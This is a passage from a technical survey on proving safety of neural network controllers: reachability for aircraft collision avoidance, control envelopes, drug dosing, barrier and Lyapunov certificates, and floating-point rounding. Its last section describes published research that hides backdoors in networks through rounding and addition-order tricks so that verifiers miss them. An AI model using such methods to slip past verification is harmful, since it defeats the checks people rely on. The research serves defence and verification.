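Proving properties of single decisions is not enough to rule out a collision. The proof has to follow the aircraft and the networks together over time, as Clavière and colleagues did for encounters at equal altitude. These encounters use only five of the 45 networks, one for each possible piece of previous advice. The ownship flies at 700 feet per second and the intruder flies in a straight line at 600. Once per second the system reads the state, and its advice sets the ownship's turn rate for the following second to zero, or to 1.5 or 3 degrees per second in either direction. An encounter begins when the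 intruder is 8,000 feet away. The proof must show that the intruder never comes within 500 feet and is out of range again within 20 seconds.

The program represents the reachable states by boxes, each paired with the advice currently in force. For each second, it computes boxes that enclose the states during that second and at its end, as in the continuous-time proofs for decision trees. It then bounds the network's five scores over the box and finds every piece of advice whose score could be the lowest. It makes a separate copy of the final box for each of these pieces of advice.

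The excess grows in several ways. The wrapping effect enlarges the boxes as the aircraft turn. Larger boxes lead to wider bounds on the scores, so the program may have to include advice that the network never gives, which adds more unreachable states. Making five copies of each box at every step would produce about 95 trillion boxes after 20 seconds, so the program repeatedly merges the two closest boxes with the same advice until at most five remain.

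Merging can combine very different trajectories. If one aircraft turns hard left for a second, another turns hard right, and both then fly straight, their headings differ by 6 degrees, yet the program may put both trajectories in one box. The definition of "closest" makes this more likely because it adds squared distances in feet to squared angles in radians, so a difference of 6 degrees, about 0.1 radians, counts no more than a tenth of a foot.

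Starting from small boxes of states keeps the bounds tighter. Clavière and colleagues divided the circle of starting positions into 629 arcs of 80 feet and the intruder's headings into 316 ranges of 0.01 radians, which gives 198,764 boxes. When a proof failed, they cut the box into eight and tried again, up to twice. They proved safety for 90.3 per cent of the starting states, but only about 75 per cent when the intruder came from the front left or front right. The calculation took about 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores. The remaining states may lead to collisions, or their bounds may just be too loose to prove safety.

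The choice of starting states makes the 90.3 per cent figure look better than it is. Clavière and colleagues include every heading that points into the circle around the ownship, but they don't account for the ownship's own speed. An intruder directly behind and flying the same way is 100 feet per second slower, so it falls out of range at once. By calculation from the two speeds, the aircraft are already moving apart in about 30 per cent of the starting states. The set also excludes an intruder directly ahead that flies the same way, although the ownship is catching up with it. They would take 75 seconds to reach the 500-foot limit, and the proof covers only 20 seconds.

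Later methods lose less precision. For example, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* combines Taylor models of the plant with backward bound propagation through the network, which preserves some of the cancellation that boxes lose. The overestimate can still build up over long periods.

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, also work backwards, calculating which states lead to a collision or to the goal. The set calculated for collisions must contain every state that might lead to one, even if it also includes some that don't. The set for the goal may contain only states that are certain to get there, even if it misses some. If all the states reachable after, for example, ten steps lie in the goal's set, the forward calculation can stop there. The backward calculations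 were considerably better than earlier ones on the paper's benchmarks, but the more precise variants still scale poorly.

### Safety for unlimited time

A step-by-step calculation of the loop covers only the steps it computes. One way to cover unlimited time is to first prove which actions are safe, without considering the network, and then check that the network always chooses one of them. A rule that gives the safe actions for each state is called a control envelope.

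The water tank from the first section has a simple invariant range, from −0.5 to 1.5. The next level is x + u/2, so from any level x in that range, an action u between −1 − 2x and 3 − 2x keeps the level in the range. This part of the proof uses only the plant. The second part checks that the network's action satisfies both limits, which requires only a single pass through the network and no derivative. The action is −3x for levels from −0.5 to 0, zero from 0 to 1, and 2 − 2x from 1 to 1.5. It satisfies both limits in each case, so a level that starts in the range stays there forever.

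Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer developed this idea into a general method, VerSAILLE, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. The envelope is a small program with several permitted choices, and the proof assistant KeYmaera X checks that the system formed by this program and the plant's differential equations is safe. In their example of one car following another, the envelope always permits full braking but permits other accelerations only under certain conditions. The proof supplies an invariant, a region that the system never leaves as long as the controller takes only actions the envelope permits.

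Another tool turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the permitted actions. The verifier then looks for a state in the invariant region where the network's action violates the formula. If there is none, the network's actions keep the state in the region, so the system is safe for all time.

For aircraft and cars, these formulas contain products and powers of the variables, but network verifiers usually accept only linear inequalities. Teuber and colleagues' second method, Mosaic, therefore encloses the nonlinear conditions between piecewise linear ones. It also divides the inputs into regions so that the verifier doesn't analyse the same region repeatedly. For their aircraft networks, this produced about 19,000 queries, whereas simply expanding the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion.

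The linear conditions are only approximate, so a counterexample to them may not violate the original nonlinear conditions. But each counterexample comes with a region in which every neuron stays either active or inactive, so the network is affine there. Mosaic substitutes this affine formula into the original conditions and uses a solver to check them exactly. The solver has to handle only the few input variables, not the neurons. Given enough time, Mosaic can therefore prove that a network obeys the envelope or find a real violation.

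### Two safe networks and six unsafe ones

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks that are related to ACAS Xu and give vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Each network has 270 ReLUs. A collision here means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their text has "or" instead of "and", which would count aircraft miles apart at the same height as colliding. The envelope and its invariant come from an earlier proof by Jeannin and colleagues.

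The analysis covered intruders in level flight, height differences up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of the ownship up to 100 feet per second and times of 6 to 40 seconds before the aircraft meet. The system chooses a network based on its previous advice, and the table gives the result for each network.

| Previous advice | Result | Hours | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | 0 |
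| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | 0 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

The run times for the unsafe networks are long because the program listed every region with violations. It found the first one in 2 to 83 minutes. A violation means only that the network's advice was outside the envelope, which might be stricter than necessary, but Teuber and colleagues also show that some violations lead to avoidable collisions. In one example, the network's advisory to the ownship changes from a climb to a descent at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the aircraft collide six seconds later.

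The "do not climb" result depended on the exact check, since the linear approximation alone produced false counterexamples.

The safety results for the two networks are limited in three ways. The analysis ignores the advice "clear of conflict", so a network that always gave that advice would pass. The system switches networks when its advice changes, and it may switch to one of the six unsafe ones. The results also hold only if the intruder flies level. When it could climb or descend, Teuber and colleagues found violations in these two networks as well.

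Teuber and colleagues used the same method to check a network they had trained to steer a Zeppelin in changing wind. The network did very well on average, but the verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the state space, where an unlikely gust could make it fail.

### Drug doses

The division between plant and network also works outside transport. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a network that computes doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs. Every 12 hours, it takes as input the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose.

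In their model, t hours after a dose D, that dose contributes

C(D, t) = D·k_a/(V(k_a − k_e)) · (e^(−k_e·t) − e^(−k_a·t))

to the concentration, where k_a and k_e are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug and V is a volume. The contribution peaks after ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a − k_e) hours. For example, if k_a is 1 per hour and k_e is 0.1, the peak comes after about 2.6 hours and equals 0.77·D/V.

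Write κ for the peak per unit of dose, c for the current concentration and L for the safe limit. The network π then has to satisfy

c + κ·π(c) ≤ L

for every c from 0 to L and all permitted values of the other inputs. The exponentials appear only in the constant κ, so the condition is linear in the concentration and the dose, and the network verifier Marabou can check it.

The proof assistant Rocq checks the argument that the total stays below L for unlimited time. If doses are at least as far apart as the time to the peak, every earlier dose is past its peak when the next one is due. The drug left from earlier doses can then only decline, and the new dose adds at most κ·π(c), so the total stays below L until the next decision. This general proof covers any patient's constants, but Marabou has to check the network separately for each set of constants. Marabou's result is an axiom in the Rocq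 proof, so Rocq doesn't check it.

The theorem has a gap because Sirman and colleagues' definition of the total counts only the doses the network has given. The theorem allows a patient to start with some of the drug in the blood, and the network uses that concentration to choose the first dose, but the total omits it. Suppose a patient starts at the limit L and the first dose is zero. In the model, the network's input at the second decision is a concentration of 0, so it may give a dose that peaks at L. The real concentration would then exceed L, because some of the original drug is still in the blood.

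The gap should be easy to close by including the initial amount in the total. This amount also declines, so the induction would still work, and the network condition would stay the same. That condition guarantees only that the patient doesn't get too much of the drug, so a network that gave almost none would also satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on synthetic data and did not evaluate how well it treats patients.

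### A limit in principle

No algorithm can determine for every network and plant whether the closed loop reaches a given set of states. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this even for a plant whose next state is simply the network's output. The result already holds with three state variables, six hidden layers and a single starting state.

As in the proof for decision trees, the controller simulates a counter machine. A tree can use a threshold to find the current instruction, but a ReLU network is continuous and can't jump. It doesn't have to, because the instruction numbers are integers. The score s from earlier in this section, with another ReLU around it, gives

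ReLU(ReLU(z) − 2·ReLU(z − 1)),

which is 1 at z = 1 and 0 at every other integer. By shifting z, the network can switch on the calculation for one instruction and leave the others off. The rest of the argument is the same as for trees.

Keeping the state within fixed limits doesn't remove the difficulty in general. Siegelmann and Sontag had earlier proved a similar result for recurrent networks whose neurons return values between 0 and 1.

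The theorem rules out an algorithm that works for all systems, but it doesn't prevent a proof about a particular one. The proof for the water tank covered unlimited time with only a few inequalities. For plants that switch between linear formulas, a program can also, in principle, eventually find any failure by checking whether the loop reaches the unsafe states in one step, then in two, and so on.

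If the system is safe, that search never ends. A second program could meanwhile look for a region that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and that the system never leaves. It would prove safety in many of the safe cases but not all of them. If it succeeded in all of them, the two programs together would decide every case, which the theorem rules out.

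## Barrier and Lyapunov functions: one proof for a whole region

In the previous section, the safety proofs for aircraft and drug doses each relied on an invariant condition that people had worked out for the plant. A barrier certificate describes an invariant region C as the set of states x with h(x) ≥ 0, where the function h can itself be a trained network. The system is safe for unlimited time if C contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and no trajectory leaves C.

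### Nagumo's condition for smooth functions

Suppose the closed loop is x′ = f(x) and h has a continuous derivative. Along a trajectory, h changes at the rate ∇h(x)·f(x). A trajectory can leave C only through the boundary, where h = 0, so it is enough to check that

∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ 0 for every x with h(x) = 0.

This is the smooth case of a theorem by Mitio Nagumo from 1942. One of its two assumptions is that the gradient ∇h isn't zero on the boundary of C. If h(x) = x³, for example, C is the set x ≥ 0 and the gradient at 0 is 0. Without this assumption, a velocity of −1 at 0 would pass the test, although it carries the state out of C.

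The other assumption is that f is locally Lipschitz, meaning Lipschitz near every state. The velocity f(x) = −2√|x| is continuous but not Lipschitz near 0. With h(x) = x, it passes the test because the velocity at the boundary is 0, but x(t) = −t² is a solution that starts at 0 and leaves C.

A ReLU controller satisfies this assumption if the plant does, but a decision tree does not, because its action jumps. The test uses only the controller's output, so kinks don't affect it, even on the boundary. For example, let the water tank from the first section run in continuous time, with x′ = π(x)/2, and take h(x) = x(1 − x), which is positive between 0 and 1. The network π has kinks at both ends of this range, but its output is 0 there, so the product is 0 and the test succeeds.

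The harder case is when h has kinks, as it does when the certificate is a ReLU network.

### What goes wrong at a corner

The function h(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| is a ReLU network with four hidden neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The set C is a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The function h is affine in each quadrant, with gradient (−1, −1) in the first quadrant and different signs in the others.

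Under the flow x′ = −x, ∇h·f equals |x₁| + |x₂| in all four quadrants. This sum is 1 on the boundary, so every state there moves inward.

Under the rotation x′ = (−x₂, x₁), a state starting at the corner (1, 0) follows the unit circle and leaves the diamond at once. Its velocity at the corner is (0, 1). The gradient above the corner, (−1, −1), gives a product of −1, which correctly shows that h falls. The gradient below it, (−1, 1), gives 1. But a library that sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 computes the gradient at the corner as (−1, 0). The product is then 0, so the corner wrongly passes the test.

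A program that checks the whole boundary would still reject this diamond, because the rotation also fails the test away from the kinks. At (0.9, 0.1), the product is −0.8. The convention is a bigger problem when the entire boundary lies on kinks. An example is h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which, as shown earlier, equals x but has a computed slope of 0 at x = 0. Here C is the set x ≥ 0, and its only boundary point is 0. The test therefore accepts every closed loop, including x′ = −1, which takes the state out of C.

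Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, criticise earlier verifiers for treating the derivative of ReLU as a step function, because the theorem for smooth h then no longer applies. The example above shows that the result can also be false. The error comes from choosing one slope. A program avoids this error by letting each undecided neuron have any slope in [0, 1] and requiring the product to be non-negative for every choice of slopes.

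### Two tangent cones

One can also describe directly which velocities keep a state in C. Write d(y, C) for the distance from a point y to C. There are two common definitions of the allowed directions v at a boundary point x:

- The Bouligand tangent cone contains v if the lower limit of d(x + tv, C)/t is 0 as t falls to 0.
- The Clarke tangent cone contains v if d(x′ + tv, C)/t tends to 0 as t falls to 0 and x′ approaches x within C.

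Roughly, a Bouligand direction leads from x into C or along its edge. A Clarke direction must do the same from every point of C near x.

At the corner (1, 0) of the diamond, both cones consist of the directions with v₁ ≤ −|v₂|. They contain (−1, 0), the velocity of the inward flow, but not (0, 1), the velocity of the rotation.

The cones differ where a corner points into C. Let h(x) = x₂ + |x₁|, so that C lies above an upside-down V with its tip at the origin. The direction (1, 0) leads from the tip into C, so it is in the Bouligand cone there. But the same direction leads out of C from points on the left edge, such as (−0.1, −0.1), however close they are to the tip. The Clarke cone at the tip therefore excludes (1, 0) and contains only directions with v₂ ≥ |v₁|.

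Ren and colleagues use a theorem from a textbook by Francis Clarke and others. If f is locally Lipschitz and C is closed, the following statements are equivalent:

- no trajectory leaves C
- f(x) is in the Bouligand cone at every boundary point x
- f(x) is in the Clarke cone at every boundary point x

The smaller cone gives an equivalent condition because each condition must hold at every point of the boundary. For example, a constant velocity of (1, 0) passes the Bouligand test at the tip of the V but fails it at every other point of the left edge.

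### One check for each linear region

In *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023) gave the first of two exact conditions for ReLU networks. Every boundary point must belong to a linear region such that the velocity at that point leads into the region or along its edge, and the product of the region's gradient with the velocity is non-negative. This is the Bouligand cone condition written out for a network, although they attribute it to the Clarke cone.

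The condition at a corner depends on which regions meet there, so a program has to check the intersections of regions as well as the regions themselves. If n regions share a point, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check.

Ren and colleagues use the Clarke cone, which has a simpler form. They call a linear region valid if the boundary of C either cuts through its interior or contains one of its flat sides. Their theorem states that no trajectory leaves C exactly when, for every valid region with gradient w,

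w·f(x) ≥ 0 for every boundary point x in that region, including its edges.

One version of the theorem has a strict inequality, which must be a mistake, because a state can move along the boundary without leaving C. The theorem assumes that h is zero only on the boundary of C, which rules out flat areas where h = 0.

Intersections need no separate check because each region includes its own edges. The program tests a corner once for every valid region that contains it, and these tests together define the Clarke cone there. The corner (1, 0) of the diamond belongs to two regions. The condition is −v₁ − v₂ ≥ 0 in one and −v₁ + v₂ ≥ 0 in the other, and together they give v₁ ≤ −|v₂|, as before. A region that touches the boundary only at a corner needs no test, because the valid regions already cover the whole boundary.

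To find the valid regions, the program starts with one point where h is positive and one where it is negative. It halves the segment between them until it finds a valid region, then moves to neighbouring regions through the sides that the boundary crosses. This finds every valid region if the boundary is connected.

For each region, a solver then looks for a boundary point where w·f(x) < 0. If f is a polynomial, the solver Z3 can determine whether such a point exists. For functions such as sines, the program uses dReal, which allows a small numerical error. If dReal returns "no solution", this proves that no such point exists, but "possible solution" is inconclusive. The program therefore runs a numerical minimiser first, and any point it finds with a negative product disproves the certificate.

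To complete the proof, we check that the starting set lies inside C and the unsafe set lies outside it. If the starting set is connected, it lies inside C as long as it doesn't touch the boundary and one of its points is in C. A connected unsafe set can be checked the same way, using a point outside C.

Ren and colleagues tested 24 networks on four systems. The table gives the running times in seconds for some of them.

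| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | One check per region | 2023 method | Result of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 32 | 3.9 | 24 | proved |
| Arch3 | 2 | 128 | 205 | 198, no verdict | disproved |
| Arch3 | 2 | 96 + 96 | 774 | 1,645, no verdict | disproved |
| Complex | 3 | 96 + 96 | 19,686 | out of memory | proved |
| Linear4d | 4 | 24 + 24 | 22,571 | out of memory | disproved |
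| Decay | 6 | 12 + 12 | 31,113 | out of memory | disproved |

The new method proved 17 certificates and disproved the other seven. The 2023 method proved only five, all for the system with two variables, and those results assume that its numerical solver found the true minima. Running time depends more on the number of state variables than on the number of neurons. Checking a network with 24 neurons and six variables took more than eight hours, while checking one with 192 neurons and two variables took 13 minutes.

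### When the controller can still choose its action

The theorem of Ren and colleagues applies to a fixed controller, which is part of f. In their 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues ask the harder question of whether a controller exists that can keep the state in C within the limits on its actions. A function h for which such a controller exists is called a control barrier function.

Corners are a greater problem here. In their example, the diamond has to contain the system

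x₁′ = x₁ + u,  x₂′ = −x₁ + 5x₂,

where the action u can be any number. At every boundary point except the corners, some action keeps the state in the diamond. Just to the right of the top corner, at (0.01, 0.99), the action has to be at most −4.95. Just to the left, at (−0.01, 0.99), it has to be at least 4.97. At the corner (0, 1) itself, x₂ grows at rate 5 whatever the controller does, so the state leaves.

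No continuous controller can satisfy the requirements on both sides of the corner. A controller that jumps between them pushes the state onto the vertical axis from both sides, and the state then slides up the axis and out through the corner. This resembles the sliding motion in the first section.

*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) speeds up the check by trying simple conditions first. Suppose the action is unlimited and affects the velocity through a constant matrix G. A region with gradient w then has a suitable action unless w·G = 0. Where several regions meet, one large action works for all of them if some component of w·G has the same sign in each. In the example above, the signs on the two sides of the top corner are opposite, so this shortcut correctly does not apply.

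SEEV also trains networks that are easier to check. It penalises differences between the on-off patterns of nearby boundary points, which reduces the number of regions on the boundary. For a spacecraft docking task with six variables, the number fell from 6,371 to 627, and the certificate covered as much of the safe region as before. For one of the obstacle-avoidance networks, the number fell from 40 to 13, but the coverage shrank by 6 per cent.

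| Task | State variables | Layers × neurons | Regions on boundary | SEEV | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 2 × 256 | 15 | 2.5 s | 315 s |
| Obstacle avoidance | 3 | 1 × 128 | 5,778 | 20.6 s | 207 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 6 | 4 × 8 | 4,918 | 60.1 s | 299 s |
| Test system hi-ord₈ | 8 | 4 × 16 | 3,984 | 22.4 s | over 3 hours |

In all but the spacecraft tasks, the simple conditions were enough to decide every case, and the program spent no time on intersections. The times aren't directly comparable with those of Ren and colleagues, because the systems are different and a controller that can still choose its action often makes the condition easier to satisfy.

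### Building a barrier from several smaller ones

Samanipour and Poonawala (2026), in *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control*, construct a barrier by linear programming instead of training one. They start with a fixed controller and approximate the closed loop with a small ReLU network, whose linear regions serve as cells. The barrier is also affine in each cell. It has to satisfy

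∇h(x)·f̂(x) ≥ −αh(x)

throughout the domain, where f̂ is the approximate velocity and α is a positive constant. This is stronger than Nagumo's condition, since it also limits how fast h can fall inside C. In return, it is easy to solve. Within a cell both sides are affine in x, so it is enough to check the cell's corners. For a fixed α, the unknown coefficients of h also enter linearly.

The region depends on α, and choosing α in advance can make the region too small. Samanipour and Poonawala therefore solve the problem for several values of α and take the union of the resulting regions. The union is invariant because a trajectory that starts in one of the regions stays in that region. Its barrier is the maximum of the individual barriers, which is also piecewise affine.

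All this concerns the approximate system, so the program then checks each flat piece of the boundary against the true equations of motion. If a state fails this check, the program measures the approximation error there, allows for an error of that size in the surrounding cell, and solves the linear program again.

| System | Construction | Check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with limited torque | 34 s | 12 s | 46 s |
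| Two-variable test system | 57 s | 23 s | 80 s |
| Cart and pole with limited force | 1,349 s | 117 s | 1,466 s |

For the pendulum, the union of three regions was larger than any one of them. Samanipour and Poonawala also compare their 80 seconds with the 315 seconds the 2023 method takes for a network with two layers of 256 neurons. SEEV checks a network of that size in 2.5 seconds.

These regions still lack a complete proof, for two reasons. The check on each flat piece is a minimisation by an ordinary numerical solver, which can miss the true minimum. The check also looks for a suitable action on each piece separately, so it would accept the diamond in the example above if the action could range from −10 to 10, even though no controller can keep the state inside it. Checking the original controller with its output clipped would fix the second problem, because that controller is a single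 Lipschitz function and the theorem of Ren and colleagues applies to it.

### Lyapunov functions in discrete time

A barrier certificate proves that the state stays in a region, but not that it approaches the target. A Lyapunov function V does both. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and decreases along every trajectory. For a closed loop x_{t+1} = g(x_t), Li and colleagues require

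V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some κ between 0 and 1. After t steps, V is then at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value.

This condition compares two values of V and uses no derivatives, so it still applies where g or V has a kink. For example, suppose the water tank's target is 0 and its controller is 1.5·ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). The next level is x/2 if x is positive and x/4 if x is negative. With V(x) = |x|, the condition holds for κ = 1/2, even though both g and V have a kink at the target.

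The condition usually holds only in part of the state space, such as the set where V is below some value ρ. Verifiers like α,β-CROWN work on boxes, and this set is rarely a box. Li and colleagues therefore choose a box B around the target and have the verifier prove that every state x in B satisfies one of two statements:

- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) is also in B

Then every trajectory that starts in B with V below ρ converges to the target. The proof must show that g(x) stays in B because V could be below ρ outside B, where the verifier has checked nothing.

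The verifier treats V, the plant and the controller as one large function and bounds it with the straight-line method from the previous section, splitting the box where necessary. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces of the box at once. Solvers such as dReal are also rigorous, but according to Zhang, Gao and colleagues, these solvers are typically limited to three state variables or small networks.

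The training method affects how hard the proof is. A common approach looks for counterexamples, which are states that violate the condition, and adds them to the training data. Certified training instead uses gradient descent to improve the verifier's bounds directly, which is possible because the bounds are differentiable in the network's weights. For a quadrotor moving in a plane, Li and colleagues report that a model from certified training was five times as fast to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

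### Why the target itself is difficult

At the target, V(g(x)) and V(x) are both zero, so the condition has no margin there. Nearby, the margin is positive but tiny, and small errors in the bounds can exceed it.

The tank example shows why splitting doesn't solve this. On an interval [a, a + w] with a > 0, interval arithmetic bounds V(g(x)) above by (a + w)/2 and V(x) below by a. For these bounds to prove that V decreases, w must be less than a, so the intervals have to get narrower towards the target. About ten of them cover the levels from 1 down to 0.001, but no finite number of them reaches 0. Higher precision doesn't help either, because the overestimate shrinks only as fast as the margin.

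One solution is to allow a small tolerance. An example program by Li and colleagues checks that

V(g(x)) − V(x) + 0.1·V(x) < 10⁻⁶.

This gives V(x_{t+1}) < 0.9·V(x_t) + 10⁻⁶, so for a trajectory that stays in the box, V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵ and may stop there. The state comes very close to the target but may never reach it. The condition needs the term 0.1·V(x) because without it V could rise slightly at every step. A simplified version earlier in the tutorial omits this term and requires only V(g(x)) − V(x) < ε.

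The same calculation works for disturbances such as gusts of wind. If a disturbance adds at most ν to V in one step and ν ≤ κρ, then V cannot rise above ρ, because (1 − κ)ρ + ν ≤ ρ.

For differential equations, Li and colleagues leave out a small region around the target. They choose two levels c₁ < c₂ and prove that ∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −κV(x) whenever V(x) lies between them. If the set where V ≤ c₂ reaches the edge of the box, the velocity must also not point out of the box there. Every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ then enters the set where V ≤ c₁ within time ln(c₂/c₁)/κ and stays there. This version requires V to be differentiable, so using a ReLU network as V requires further work at its kinks.

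A separate argument can cover the region that the verifier leaves out. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses an interval-based solver outside a small ball around the target and a linear approximation of the closed loop inside it. The approximation works near the target, where intervals fail, because its error shrinks faster than the margin. If V decreases at a rate of at least a·r² under the linear approximation at distance r from the target, and the error in that rate is at most b·r³, then V decreases under the true dynamics at every distance below a/b.

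A linear approximation requires a derivative at the target. Hu and colleagues use the smooth function tanh in their networks and remove the biases so that the controller's output at the target is exactly zero. With ReLU, removing the biases would put kinks at the target, so the approximation would usually not exist. Their proof is about a model of the plant that they identify from measurements, and it carries over to the real plant only if its equations of motion are a combination of functions that they know in advance.

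ReLU networks allow another way to cover the target if the plant is also piecewise linear. Close enough to the target, the only kinks are those that pass through it. If the target is at the origin, halving the state there halves both V(g(x)) and V(x), so it is enough to check the surface of a small box around the origin. In the tank example, checking the levels −0.1 and 0.1 proves the condition for every level in between.

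### Contraction

A Lyapunov function requires knowing the target in advance. A contraction proof instead shows that any two trajectories approach each other. If the closed-loop map g also maps a closed region into itself, the region contains exactly one resting state, and every trajectory that starts in the region converges to it. This follows from Banach's fixed point theorem, applied here to the closed loop instead of a Newton-like map.

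The usual condition for contraction involves the Jacobian J(x) of the closed loop. One chooses a matrix M(x) for each state, which defines how to measure small distances there, and requires that

vᵀJ(x)ᵀM(g(x))J(x)v ≤ ρ²·vᵀM(x)v for every vector v,

with a constant ρ below 1. (This ρ is a rate, not the level of V from before.) If M is always the identity, the condition means that J(x) shortens every vector by at least the factor ρ.

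This requires g to be differentiable. Li and colleagues remove that assumption by comparing pairs of nearby states directly. For a state x and a small displacement δ, let Δ = g(x + δ) − g(x). The condition becomes

ΔᵀM(g(x))Δ ≤ ρ²·δᵀM(x)δ

for every x in the region and every δ whose components are at most ε in size. The closed loop only has to be continuous, so ReLU controllers are allowed. Small displacements are enough because a path between two distant states can be cut into short pieces. Each piece shrinks at least by the factor ρ in one step, and so does the whole path. The region has to be connected, and a separate proof, such as one with a Lyapunov function, has to show that trajectories stay in it.

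Avoiding the derivative makes the proof harder in two ways. The verifier has to cover all pairs of x and δ, which doubles the number of variables. Both sides of the inequality are also zero whenever δ = 0, so the problem that Lyapunov functions have at a single target occurs at every state in the region. Li and colleagues state the verifier's final condition as a strict inequality, which cannot hold at δ = 0, so a proof needs a tolerance or a separate argument there.

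Bounds on the Jacobian avoid this difficulty, since a derivative describes what happens as δ shrinks to zero. For a controller with kinks, the bounds must cover every matrix in the generalised Jacobian. In the tank example, the slopes at the kink range from 1/4 to 1/2. The distance between any two water levels therefore at least halves at each step, and 0 is the only equilibrium.

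## Exact arithmetic, running code and machine-checked certificates

The proofs in the previous sections concern functions of real numbers. A deployed controller rounds after almost every operation, so it computes a slightly different function. Near a kink or a threshold, a small rounding error can change which formula applies.

### One neuron near zero

If a neuron computes ReLU(1 − 0.7a − 0.2b − 0.1c) and all three inputs are 1, its pre-activation is 0 with the weights as written. But a computer stores binary approximations of the weights, and with these the exact pre-activation is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the neuron should be on.

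In double precision, the result depends on the order of addition. A program that adds 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in that order and subtracts the total from 1 gets 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the neuron is on. If it adds 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 instead, the total rounds to exactly 1, so the neuron is off.

This hardly changes the neuron's output, but it changes the slope that automatic differentiation returns. In a decision tree that tests whether the same sum is positive, it changes the action.

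The error can also be large when big terms cancel. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which evaluates to 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision.

### Why a simulator can leave a proved orbit

The states of a proved orbit are real numbers, which machine numbers usually cannot represent exactly. The function f(x) = 1 − 2·max(0, x) from the pendulum section has a fixed point at 1/3. The nearest double-precision number is too small by 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁷, and each step doubles the error. A simulation that starts there reaches 0 at step 54 and then alternates between 1 and −1 forever. The simulation's arithmetic happens to be exact, so it leaves the fixed point only because the starting state was rounded.

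The pendulum's 28-step orbit is unstable too. Errors grow ninefold per turn, so an error of 10⁻¹⁶ in the angle reaches 0.1 radians after about 16 turns, or 22 seconds. For the cart and pole, even the step size used in the proof may not be exactly representable as a floating-point number.

A simulator can approximately follow a stable orbit despite rounding errors. The decision tree with the damped plant has a cycle between 0.105 and −0.105, and each step multiplies deviations from it by 0.9. If rounding adds at most η per step, a trajectory that starts close to the cycle ends up within about 10η of it. With η = 10⁻¹⁶, the trajectory never comes near the threshold at 0, so the tree always takes the intended branch.

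A proof about a region in exact arithmetic also holds for the running code if its margin is larger than the rounding error. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, study how large that error can be. A proof needs a deterministic bound, because a probabilistic one allows exceptions.

### Networks that passed a verifier and then misbehaved

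In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) constructed images that fooled networks a verifier had declared robust. They also showed that someone who can change a network's weights can make the verifier CROWN return wrong results. A year later, Zombori and colleagues hid a backdoor in a network by exploiting numerical errors in the optimisation solver that some verifiers use.

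Szász and colleagues' attack works even if the verifier handles its own rounding correctly. It relies on sums such as

1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³.

Evaluated from left to right in double precision, the sum 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ gives 2, the true value. If the program starts with 2⁵³ and then adds the 1s, it loses each 1 to rounding and gets 0. Interval arithmetic in the first order gives exactly [2, 2], which is correct for the real-valued sum but doesn't contain the 0 that the running code may produce. In the second order it gives [0, 4], which contains both results.

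They added neurons with sums like this to a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each modified network behaves normally under some ways of computing the sum and misclassifies nearly everything under others. One was 0.11 per cent accurate when a graphics processor handled one image at a time in PyTorch, and 98.11 per cent accurate when it handled ten at a time.

Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier configurations on 100 images. All ten missed both a backdoor triggered by the precision of the arithmetic and the hardest of three backdoors triggered by the order of addition. That last backdoor never went off in the eight environments they tried, so it remains a hypothetical failure. The networks were deliberately built to be malicious, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce sums this sensitive to precision or order. The results matter most to someone approving a controller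 from an untrusted supplier.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds contain the running code's outputs if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the code. This is realistic for a controller on a small processor that always adds in the same order. On graphics processors the order can vary between runs, so the verifier would need to find an order that gives the lowest or highest possible result, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard.

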